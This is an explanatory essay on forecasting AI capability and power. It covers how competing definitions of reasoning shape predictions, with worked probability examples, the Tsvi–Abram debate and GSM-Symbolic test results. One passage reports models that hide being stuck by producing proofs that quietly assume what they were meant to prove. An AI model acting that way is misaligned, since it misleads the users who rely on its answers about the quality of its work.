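# Forecasting AI power: how the meaning of reasoning changes the prediction, and how to choose measures of it

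## Why forecasts of AI power turn on the word reasoning

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, by what date, and with what consequences. Researchers, companies and governments all make such forecasts, some with statistical models and some by informed guesswork, and their answers differ enormously. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, while others expect that to take decades, often after looking at the same test results. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "reasoning". Almost any account of how an AI system could do a scientist's job involves reasoning, so forecasters who define the word differently also disagree about how much of it today's systems have and what more of it would bring.

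The systems in question are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A developer trains a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that has also been trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The steps it writes are called its chain of thought. In December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was new, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compared this method to a person working through a maths problem with pen and paper.

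Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. The practical maximum can be lower than 100% because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites analyses estimating that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so saturation there sets in somewhere above 90%. Scores that level off at that point reflect the limit of the test, and the models may still be improving.

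### Capability and power

Capability means the tasks a system can do, while power means the effect it has in the world, such as taking over AI research. Forecasters often switch from one to the other without saying so.

Kapoor and Narayanan made the distinction central to their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the whole debate, and they propose to unpack it into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and consider it more important than intelligence for judging how AI will affect society. They mean mainly humanity's power, which technology increases. Most forecasters also want to know whether an ability will be used, which this definition leaves out.

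The rest of the essay is largely about that missing step. Kapoor and Narayanan separate invention (new methods, such as language models) from innovation (products that people can use), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process by which use spreads). AI has an effect only as people use it, and each stage has its own speed limit. They use electricity as their historical model. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. They therefore predict slow effects even if capabilities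 keep advancing rapidly, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should much change anyone's opinion of their thesis. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) draws a similar distinction in economic terms: capability makes productivity gains possible but does not guarantee them.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly automate AI research. The group thinks that replacing the concept of intelligence with that of power hides something important. It borrows from a joke paper that applies the usual arguments against superintelligence to size, concluding that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has no single agreed measure. It is hard to say whether a long thin snake is larger than a human, but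 a jumbo jet clearly is, and the group expects some future systems to exceed people in intelligence just as clearly.

Its other objection, which bears more directly on forecasting, is that the most important users of AI are the AI companies. They face little regulation and know their own products well, so very little delays their use of a new capability in research. This is a good argument about automated AI research, but a weaker one about outcomes that depend on thousands of cautious hospitals or courts changing how they work. If a forecast of "powerful AI" does not name the outcome, readers can't tell which argument applies.

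### Constructs and proxies

The vocabulary psychologists use for measurement is useful here. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, borrow the example of anxiety from the dictionary of the American Psychological Association. Anxiety is a construct, a quality that we cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. To study it, a psychologist chooses a measurable proxy, such as a score on a questionnaire, withdrawal from a stressful situation, or arousal of the nervous system. An operational definition gives the procedure for detecting or measuring the construct, for instance "a person is anxious if they score above 15 on this questionnaire". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is intended to measure. A fast pulse on its own has little construct validity as a measure of anxiety,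 because exercise also raises the pulse.

Reasoning is a construct in the same sense, and a benchmark score is one proxy for it. Lawrence and Maasch complain that AI researchers often define reasoning imprecisely or not at all, which creates an "illusion of shared understanding". Without an operational definition, nobody can check the construct validity of a reasoning test. They point out that even the answer to a basic question, such as whether reasoning emerges by itself as models grow, is "contingent on how reasoning is defined". They define reasoning as the exact application of rules, which is one of several competing definitions.

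Forecasters also use proxies to stand in for a future outcome, and a test that measures reasoning well can predict that outcome badly. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, give the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass although lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The exam may be a fair measure of legal reasoning, but it could still be a poor guide to whether AI will replace lawyers if much of their job consists of something else.

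### Four ways a definition changes a forecast

Suppose someone predicts that AI will take over AI research once it can reason well enough. The definition of reasoning most obviously affects the threshold. If reasoning means solving hard problems by whatever means, the threshold can be a score, and the forecaster only has to predict when some model will reach it. A score is not enough if reasoning means following rules exactly, because, as Lawrence and Maasch note, a model can produce fluent, reasoning-like text while the answer itself comes from memory or a guess. The forecaster then has to wait for evidence of how the model got its answer, which may come years after the score or not at all.

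Forecasters who agree on the wording of a threshold may also disagree about how capable current models are. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2024 that reasonable people could differ over whether AI progress had already slowed down, because capability is a construct "that's highly sensitive to how you measure it". Suppose a model scores 80% on a maths benchmark. One forecaster takes the score to mean that the model is most of the way to the threshold. Another suspects that the model saw similar problems in training, discounts the score heavily, and starts the forecast from a much lower level.

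The definition of reasoning also affects which trend a forecaster extends. When o1 appeared, its improvement over OpenAI's earlier models was large in maths, physics and the law-school admission test, smaller in biology and econometrics, and negligible in English. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this made sense, since extra steps help most when a problem has a clear right answer. A forecaster who defined reasoning as solving such problems would have extended the steepest trend, while one who also counted judgement in writing or interpretation would have extended a flatter one from the same results. Newer models have long since overtaken o1, but forecasters still have to choose which results to include in a trend line.

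The definition of reasoning also affects how much a forecaster can infer from a measured gain. In a person, skill at difficult proofs is decent evidence of competence at other intellectual work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to be different, with superhuman ability in some domains and subhuman ability in others. If they are right, a gain in one domain may be weak evidence of ability in another. However, Epoch AI observes that scores on benchmarks of mathematics, computer use and coding are quite strongly correlated across models, perhaps because they reflect one underlying factor, which supports the view of reasoning as a general faculty. But this correlation is between tests, and a forecaster needs to know how well test scores predict performance at real work. Epoch AI finds that the tasks in RE-Bench, a set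 of machine-learning research problems, are unusually clean, with quick feedback and few things happening in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore does not imply that AI can automate AI research.

### Two forecasters who agree about the benchmark

A standard rule of probability shows how much this last kind of disagreement can matter. Call the event being forecast the outcome, and let the proxy be some measurable milestone on the way to it. Then:

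P(outcome) = P(outcome | proxy reached) × P(proxy reached) + P(outcome | not reached) × P(not reached)

The vertical bar means "given that". The chance of the outcome is the chance that it occurs with the proxy plus the chance that it occurs without the proxy.

Suppose two forecasters are predicting whether AI systems will do most of the research at a leading AI company by a certain date. As a proxy for this outcome, they use whether a model will score 90% on a benchmark of hard problems by the same date. Both think there is a 90% chance that a model reaches that score, and both give the outcome a 5% chance if none does. The first forecaster believes that solving such problems is reasoning and that reasoning is most of what research takes, so they give the outcome an 80% chance if a model reaches the score. The second thinks a model could reach the score without the kind of reasoning that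 research requires, so they give the outcome only a 30% chance in that case.

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.725

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.275

They end at 72.5% and 27.5%, a gap of 45 points, without any disagreement about how fast scores will rise.

Waiting for the result will probably not resolve their disagreement. If a model reaches the score, their forecasts move to 80% and 30%, and the gap grows to 50 points. Their forecasts would match, at 5%, only if no model reached the score, which both consider unlikely.

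Forecasters can also reach the same final number for different reasons. Suppose a third forecaster gives the outcome an 80% chance if a model reaches the score and 5% if none does, but thinks a model has only a 30% chance of reaching it. This forecaster also arrives at 27.5% (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70), so they and the 30% sceptic would give the same forecast in a survey. If a model then reached the score, the third forecaster's estimate would jump to 80%, while the sceptic's would barely change.

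The threshold, the present level and the trend all affect P(proxy reached), and the threshold also affects the other terms. A stricter definition of reasoning makes the proxy harder to reach, but usually makes reaching it stronger evidence that the outcome will follow, so a strict definition does not by itself make a forecast cautious. It can also raise the chance of the outcome without the proxy, which both invented forecasters put at 5%. If only a strict rule-following process counts as reasoning, AI might take over much of research without what the forecaster calls reasoning, and 5% could be far too low. Lawrence and Maasch would disagree in the case of the most ambitious outcome, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because they hold that AGI requires reasoning.

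In its analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI argues that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think advanced AI is far off, if they regard benchmarks as a less meaningful proxy for progress. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was then around 2031, meaning he gave even odds that it would arrive by that year. Erdil had argued publicly that it was several decades away.

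The invented percentages are not theirs. Doubts about benchmarks do not explain every long timeline. In the same survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. But a more accurate forecast of next year's scores would do little to settle a dispute like Lifland and Erdil's. Evidence on whether high-scoring models speed up real research would help more, as would some agreement on what a high score measures.

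## Definitions of reasoning and the forecasts drawn from them

Most of the definitions of reasoning that AI researchers argue over concern either process or outcome. On a process definition, a system reasons only if it reaches its answer in the right way. On an outcome definition, a system shows that it reasons by solving problems that require reasoning, however it solves them. Some writers instead ask how quickly a system learns, or split reasoning into easier and harder kinds. Forecasters base predictions on their definitions, and these predictions can turn out wrong, even though no observation can refute the definitions themselves, because people may use a word as they please.

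*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews several published definitions of reasoning and finds the meaning "not clear at all". A survey it quotes, by Huang and Chang, separates formal reasoning, which follows set rules and principles, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. A sceptic who says AI cannot reason could mean either kind. Checking a proof requires mostly formal reasoning, while deciding which experiment to run next also requires a good deal of informal reasoning, so the two claims lead to different forecasts.

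### Exact rule-following

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position*, a preprint subtitled *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, give an unusually detailed process definition. They describe a reasoner at each moment by its state, which consists of its beliefs B (the conclusions it has drawn so far), its evidence E (information from outside) and its rules R. To reason is to apply a rule to the beliefs and evidence, get new beliefs, and repeat. With t counting the steps:

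B(t+1) = r(B(t), E(t+1)), where r is one of the rules in R(t)

"Meta rules" can also rewrite the rule set between steps, so a system may learn its rules from data.

A short deduction shows what they count as valid. The evidence is three sentences:

1. If the pump fails, the pressure drops.
2. If the pressure drops, the alarm sounds.
3. The pump has failed.

The only rule is modus ponens, which lets the reasoner conclude Q from "if P then Q" and P. The reasoner applies this rule to sentences 1 and 3 and forms a new belief, that the pressure drops. The reasoner then applies the rule to that belief and sentence 2, and concludes that the alarm sounds.

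Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if and only if it comes from applying one of the rules to the contents of the current state. Both steps above are valid. A valid step is also sound if everything it starts from is true. If someone has taken the battery out of the alarm, sentence 2 is false, and the reasoner reaches a false conclusion by valid steps. Someone who hears the alarm and infers that the pump has failed makes an invalid step, because modus ponens does not allow inferring the "if" part of a conditional from the "then" part. The step is invalid even if the pump has failed. A program that prints both conclusions word for word because it has seen a thousand similar passages has not carried out the deduction. Neither has a program that applies modus ponens nearly always, since Lawrence and Maasch require a reasoner to execute each rule exactly, every time.

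Lawrence and Maasch draw partly on John Broome, whose *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) describes reasoning as a mental process in which you operate on the contents of your attitudes, such as beliefs, by following a rule. Broome also holds that reasoning is correct if rationality permits it, even if rationality doesn't require it. From the three sentences about the pump, for example, you may conclude that the alarm sounds, or you may stop at the conclusion about the pressure. Lawrence and Maasch adopt this view. In their account, validity doesn't depend on which rule the reasoner picks, so a system that picked its rules at random could still reason validly.

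This definition is hard to base a forecast on. Lawrence and Maasch say that intelligence and creativity may enter when a reasoner selects its rules, but their definition of validity leaves that selection out. Most of what makes a good scientist valuable lies in selecting the rules. They also admit, in an appendix, that a program which answers "4" to every question meets their standard. So does a simple program that predicts each next word from word counts, because it applies the rules of probability exactly. In a single run, a language model could be a valid reasoner about likely next words and an invalid one about pumps. Whether it reasons depends on which rules the researcher has in mind, so Lawrence and Maasch tell researchers to state them.

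Other process definitions have different requirements. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) treats the chaining of separately learned rules as a form of reasoning. People can use such chaining to answer whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine without having studied the subject, and most language models can now answer such questions too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as search and cites John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it looks for others to connect them. Lawrence and Maasch disagree, because a procedure with only one possible next step involves no search. They side with the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who associated search with discovery and reasoning with proof. But 44.7% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) agreed that reasoning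 involves search. A forecaster who agrees has a reason to expect more reasoning from more computing time per problem, since the system can try more routes. Extra time matters little to a forecaster who cares about exactness if the individual steps stay unreliable.

One objection that Lawrence and Maasch answer is that AI research has already tried rules and failed. Its proponents usually cite the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with ever more computing power have beaten systems built on human expertise. They often add that scaling up current models will be enough to produce AGI. Lawrence and Maasch reply that a system can learn its rules, so no expert has to write them. The conference version of their paper, *Position* (2026), has the new subtitle *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*. They also point to successes such as Lean,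 a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs exactly. They call the claim about scaling speculation, and note that 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a fair defence of rule-based systems, but it does not show that systems without exact rules will stop improving.

The other objection is that results matter more than guarantees. In reply, they accept that imitation is good enough for some purposes, but a benchmark covers a finite number of cases, and they expect problems with unfamiliar inputs, rare events, deliberate attacks and high-stakes decisions. They then argue that because soundness presupposes validity, any field that needs correct answers needs guarantees of valid reasoning. This doesn't follow, because soundness in their sense is a property of the steps, while users mostly want a correct answer.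 An unreliable source with a reliable checker can provide one. Their definition allows this pairing because it lets a black box select the rules. A language model that proposes proof steps and a Lean checker that applies the rules exactly would together make a valid reasoner. In mathematics, at least, the process definition gives no reason to forecast slower progress.

### Perfect and imperfect imitators

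The zombies in the preprint's subtitle are systems that talk like reasoners but have no valid reasoning steps inside. Lawrence and Maasch take the name from the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves just like a conscious person but experiences nothing. They believe imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, though they do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them. They regard a perfect one, which would behave identically to a true reasoner in all circumstances, as purely theoretical.

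Whether an AI system reasons or perfectly imitates reasoning makes no difference to a forecast of its power. An AI system affects the world through what it does, such as the code it writes or the experiments it orders. If two systems would do the same things in every circumstance, at the same speed and cost, their direct effects are the same, and a forecaster should give them the same odds of taking over AI research. People might still treat them differently. A hospital that insists on guarantees about the process could accept the system that reasons and reject the imitator, but predicting this is a matter of predicting the hospital's choices rather than the systems' abilities.

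Lawrence and Maasch's position is unclear. Their view that AGI requires reasoning should rule out zombies, yet they call it an open question whether a zombie, perfect or imperfect, could ever achieve AGI. If the question is open, they have assumed that AGI requires reasoning without showing it. They could make the claim true by defining AGI to include valid reasoning, but then a zombie might take over every research job in the world without counting as AGI, and the forecast would no longer be interesting.

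When a system imitates reasoning imperfectly, its process matters because it offers a clue to how the system will behave in untested situations. The clue is useful only if the forecaster specifies in advance where the imitation will fail. "Unfamiliar inputs" is too vague, because a critic can find both familiar and unfamiliar features in any problem and use them to explain either success or failure afterward.

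Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, accept imitation as a form of reasoning because a model that has learned to think out loud, test its lines of thought and revise them is doing part of what people do. They would rather ask whether its reasoning is human-level than whether it is human-like. But they expect it to remain brittle, because models lack common sense and grounding, meaning contact with the world that their words refer to. They discuss a 2024 argument by Felin and Holweg that language models have no causal theories of the world, so they confuse cases that have similar wording but different causes. A forecaster can test this argument by taking a problem that a model solves and changing what causes what, while keeping the wording almost the same. If new models keep getting the altered versions right, that would be evidence against the argument.

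Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a different working hypothesis, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He thinks reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought helps by making useful text easier to retrieve, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. Models improve most where a checker can grade their work during training, as in code and mathematics, and each model has an "inference horizon", a limit on how far it can follow a procedure. If the hypothesis is right, models should fail on very long problems and improve more slowly where nothing can check their answers. However, Kambhampati also says that newer models have longer horizons. If horizons keep growing, a long-range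 forecast needs an estimate of how fast, which the hypothesis doesn't include.

The reliability of a nearly exact imitator depends heavily on how long its chains of steps are and whether the steps are checked. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is right throughout with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 96% for four steps, 37% for a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. If a check catches 99 of every 100 errors and the system redoes the steps that fail, roughly one step in 10,000 still goes wrong unnoticed, and the thousand-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a mistake does not always ruin the result. Still, inexact rule-following should do most harm in long chains that nobody can check, and very little in short ones or where checking is easy.

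A process definition supports that forecast. Researchers would refute the forecast if they examined a system's internals, found that it applied rules only approximately, and then saw it remain reliable through long, unfamiliar problems with no outside check.

### Judging by results

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive" to talk about what models can do than about why they can do it. By then, OpenAI had announced that one of its reasoning models had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck says that the model reasons as a human would, but he thinks the results matter more. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute partly agrees with him. Biologists use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants models to be right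 for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where answers are hard to verify.

An outcome definition needs a way to identify which problems require reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch say that a task usually counts as a reasoning task if the average person, seeing it for the first time, would have to reason about it. This holds machines to a human standard, though they may work quite differently. Chess seemed to require reasoning until a computer beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search.

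A stricter version requires problems with many steps, where each step needs the result of the one before and a lucky guess is unlikely. Rafael Harth gives an example in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four adjacent cards each have two neighbours with the same number, and the other three have neighbours with different numbers. The task is to work out what the numbers could be.

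Putting 0 on every card fails because all seven then have matching neighbours. If the four adjacent cards are 2, 3, 4 and 5, then cards 1 and 3 are equal because they are card 2's neighbours, and cards 3 and 5 are equal because they are card 4's. In the same way, cards 2, 4 and 6 are equal. The first six cards therefore alternate between two numbers, and the seventh must differ from both, which gives 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

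Harth gave the puzzle to successive models. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of steps but was still usually wrong. By early 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were checking their conclusions and starting again when a check failed, and the company's reasoning model R1 solved the puzzle. One puzzle with one or two transcripts per model is thin evidence, but the change in method is clear enough.

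On this view, a forecaster measures how long a chain of work models can complete and extends the trend. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says the most useful framework is to measure a task by how long a human expert would need for it, and reports that software forecasts made in January 2026 looked much too conservative within about a month. The approach would look doubtful if models kept completing longer test problems but failed at jobs made up of similar steps.

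### Learning efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is about intelligence rather than reasoning, but people on the process side of the argument often cite it. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what is built into the system, experience is what it then learns from, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the tasks it must handle differ from those it has met. By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

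Two programs might play a new board game equally well even though one needed fifty practice games and the other five million. An outcome definition rates them equally, but under Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided both began with the same priors. Chollet treats skill as only the output of intelligence, and a developer with enough data can produce almost any level of it. He also built ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, to test how efficiently a system learns.

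*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all we intuitively mean by intelligence, though it grants that learning efficiently is one way of showing it. For forecasting, this doubt matters less than how much of the work being forecast has to be learned from little data. A forecaster who follows Chollet will expect fast gains where data is plentiful and slow gains where every case is new. Drawing on Chollet, Lawrence and Maasch warn that near-unlimited priors and experience make many reasoning benchmarks easy to game.

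Chollet's definition is weaker as a guide to power. A person who needs five million games to learn something will never be much use, but a developer can train a model once and run a million copies, so a model that learns inefficiently may still do an enormous amount of work. Suppose systems that still need far more data than people took over most AI research, including the parts where every problem is new. That would show that efficient learning wasn't required, which would undermine a long-range forecast based on Chollet's definition, though not the definition itself.

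### Steps that nobody can check

Harth reaches a long forecast through a different argument. He divides human intellectual work between a thought generator, which produces ideas unconsciously, and a thought assessor, which examines them deliberately, as when someone mulls over a plan and slowly sees that it is bad. In Harth's view, language models have only the generator, so they would be like a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind. They can still reason in steps by reading back what they have written, but they have no specialised part for judging it. Harth admits that his post does not properly justify this view, and some commenters reject it. One thinks the human cortex is mostly uniform, with very little special machinery for assessment.

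The forecast rests less on the brain than on three nested types of reasoning:

- **Type A** is sequential reasoning of any kind, such as the card puzzle, or seeing that a chess move allows checkmate on the next turn.
- **Type B** is the part of Type A where nobody can easily verify the result. Harth's examples include a quiet defensive retreat in chess, chosen without the help of a computer.
- **Type C** is the part of Type B that consists of forming a new concept in order to think better about a problem. "Dietary fibre" is one: it covers many different molecules and makes nutrition easier to discuss.

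In early 2025 Harth thought that models could do a little of Type A, were worse at Type B and were worst at Type C. People are not very good at long chains of steps either, but they compensate by packing hundreds or thousands of steps into a concept, which they then use as a single step. Harth argues that a model can write a three-line proof in advanced algebra because mathematicians had already done 99% of the work by inventing the terms.

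Harth assumed that the best models of the time could manage about four consecutive steps, and admits to making up that number. AGI, Harth argued, would have to outdo what a smart person can work out in ten years, which takes a great many steps. Harth also argued that models do sequential reasoning differently from brains, so human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump. Harth therefore estimated that AGI would take more than ten years, perhaps fifteen, even if everything went smoothly.

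The forecast depends mostly on how the number of steps grows. One commenter estimated that models could do mathematics tasks that take people about half an hour, and that this length was doubling every six months at the slowest. At that rate, it would reach 64 hours after seven doublings, or three and a half years. Harth replied that progress would not be exponential, and expected something more like one extra reliable step every so many months. Going from four steps to a thousand would take four years if the number doubled every six months, but 83 years if it grew by one step a month. Harth's expectation lay between the two, partly because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps. In *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, Harth also rejects a published measure of ability at long tasks and predicts that the paper behind it will not age well.

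Harth's post says what would overturn its forecast. Sequential reasoning might be "a single trick", in which case models could go from four steps to a thousand in two years, and Harth thought two or three years might be enough to find out. For Type A, progress has already proved faster than one more step every so many months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that very large software engineering (SWE) tasks are within reach. It predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at some tasks that take people years or even decades.

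The same author, though, limited the claim to tasks that are cheap and easy to check and don't need much novel thinking. Those conditions exclude most of Types B and C. The author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 nearly doubled, but only to a little under 30%. So Harth's forecast still stands only for work that is hard to check, where the accumulation of small errors also does the most harm.

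Type C is hard to test. In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for weeks, and he praised its "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026). But mathematicians can check a solution, and Harth places Type C inside Type B, so an easily verified success does not count as Type C, however inventive it is. A fairer test would be whether specialists adopt a concept that a model introduced and find some years later that they need it. For Type B, it would count against Harth if models spent months on questions with little feedback and reached conclusions that later evidence confirmed.

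### Whether current models lack an ingredient

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate published in 2025 between the AI safety researchers Tsvi and Abram, extends the worry about concepts. Abram gave about even odds that rapidly self-improving general intelligence would exist by 2029. Tsvi argues against this forecast. He thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an immensely rich search, and that people have found only a few.

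Tsvi argues that current models lack the ability to gain ideas "originarily", meaning to come to grasp an idea through their own thinking instead of copying it. The idea need not be new to the world. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and then attaches the word "chair" to the result, whereas a language model gets the concept and the word together from human writing. As evidence, Tsvi lists models' poor performance on truly novel tasks, their need for far more data than people require, and the mismatch between what they can do and what a person who knew as much could do.

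Abram had begun by arguing that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level, given the trend so far. GPT-1 wrote at about the level of an elementary school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 at the level of an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus at the level of a graduate student in 2024. Tsvi answered that a stop there is quite likely because the training data comes from humans. Abram accepted that this defeated the argument as written.

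Abram's second argument is better because it explains how a model might do better than its training data. A model that only predicts text cannot do better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can produce. Training on problems that a computer can check raises it again, since developers can keep the chains of thought that lead to right answers even if no person would have written them. Abram imagines later methods approaching the "deductive closure" of human knowledge (everything that follows from combining what people already know), and then adding whatever a model can infer from patterns in that knowledge. Abram and Tsvi disagree about whether this would include the kind of concepts Tsvi has in mind.

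Abram had also seen this weakness himself. A model could discuss category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, as well as a good textbook, but it made basic mistakes on questions that textbooks didn't cover. When asked to prove a new theorem, it tended to assume what it was supposed to prove, and in newer versions the error was only harder to spot. Tsvi would take this as evidence of the missing ingredient. Abram suspected that models had been trained to always produce an answer and never admit they were stuck, and that developers could fix this. If he is right, training models for intellectual honesty should remove most of these mistakes. If the mistakes persist, Tsvi's explanation becomes more likely.

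Abram cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. Such models have matched GPT-2 with some changes to their design and repeated passes over the text. That shows the amount of training data needed for a given level of performance is not fixed, though GPT-2 was weak by the standards of 2025.

If a model trained only on writing from before some concept existed came up with that concept unaided and went on to use it, that would also be strong evidence against Tsvi's view. This would be a better test than asking for an idea that is new to the world, since a reinvented idea can be originary too.

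A listener named Mateusz objected that Abram could find a remedy for each known weakness without showing that there were no others. Abram replied that developers who fail can try again as often as they like. He added that models need only the human abilities used in AI research to speed it up, and could then help to find the rest.

This reply is that the forecast does not depend on Tsvi's ingredient, even if Tsvi is right about it. Tsvi's own definition of AGI is consistent with this. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out, and adds that transformative AI could exist without being AGI in this sense. Someone could therefore agree with Tsvi that originary thinking is decades away and still expect AI to transform the world much sooner.

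## Controlled tests of whether language models reason

A model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer or recalled something similar from its training. Researchers try to tell which by changing only one thing about a problem. New names and numbers don't change the problem's logic, so they should not lower the accuracy of a model that follows the logic. Making a puzzle longer adds no new idea, so a system that applies rules exactly, as process definitions of reasoning require, should still solve it.

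A model's failure on such a test shows what that model could not do at the time. To forecast that later models will fail too, a researcher also needs to explain why the first model failed and why the cause will last. Success is simpler to interpret, because one model that passes refutes the claim that no language model can pass.

### School arithmetic with altered details

GSM8K, published in 2021, is a benchmark of more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right, but the problems were so widely available that the answers might have been in the training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, nearly all of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates, made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

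In one problem, Oliver picks f kiwis on Friday, s on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 3f + s. If f is 44 and s is 58, the answer is 190. If f is 30 and s is 41, the answer is 131. A pupil who could solve one version could solve the other.

The team also built a harder set in which each problem contains a remark that looks relevant and isn't. In Oliver's case, five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". The correct working stays the same:

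- Friday: 44
- Saturday: 58
- Sunday: 2 × 44 = 88
- Total: 44 + 58 + 88 = 190

The five smaller kiwis still count toward the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them from Sunday's 88 and answered 185 instead of 190.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The two added clauses require extra calculation, such as applying a discount to a phone bill above $10.

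| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. They noted that most models did better on the original problems than on the altered ones, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into training. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem before asking the one with the irrelevant remark hardly helped most of them.

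The main objection to the results with new names and numbers is that the drops in score may be due to chance. A model that would get 85% right in the long run will score anywhere from about 78% to 92% on a set of 100 problems by luck alone. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong statistical test. Mirzadeh's team concedes in an appendix that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

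The drop from irrelevant remarks is far too large to be luck, but some of it may have a more charitable explanation. School problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number. A child might also wonder why the teacher brought up the small kiwis. This explanation doesn't fit every problem, however. In another one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the question is how much he should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview cut the prices by 10% and answered $261.90.

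The team came closest to a forecast when it suggested that more training data would not improve models' reasoning. It had trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added clause, and the model became slightly better at those but worse at problems with two. But o1-preview scored 94% on problems with two added clauses, only two points below its score on the originals, so a different training method had already overcome this weakness when the paper came out. The irrelevant remarks still lowered o1-preview's score by about 19 points. That was a real weakness in 2024, but stronger models lost much less than weaker ones, so the results were a poor basis for predicting that the weakness would last.

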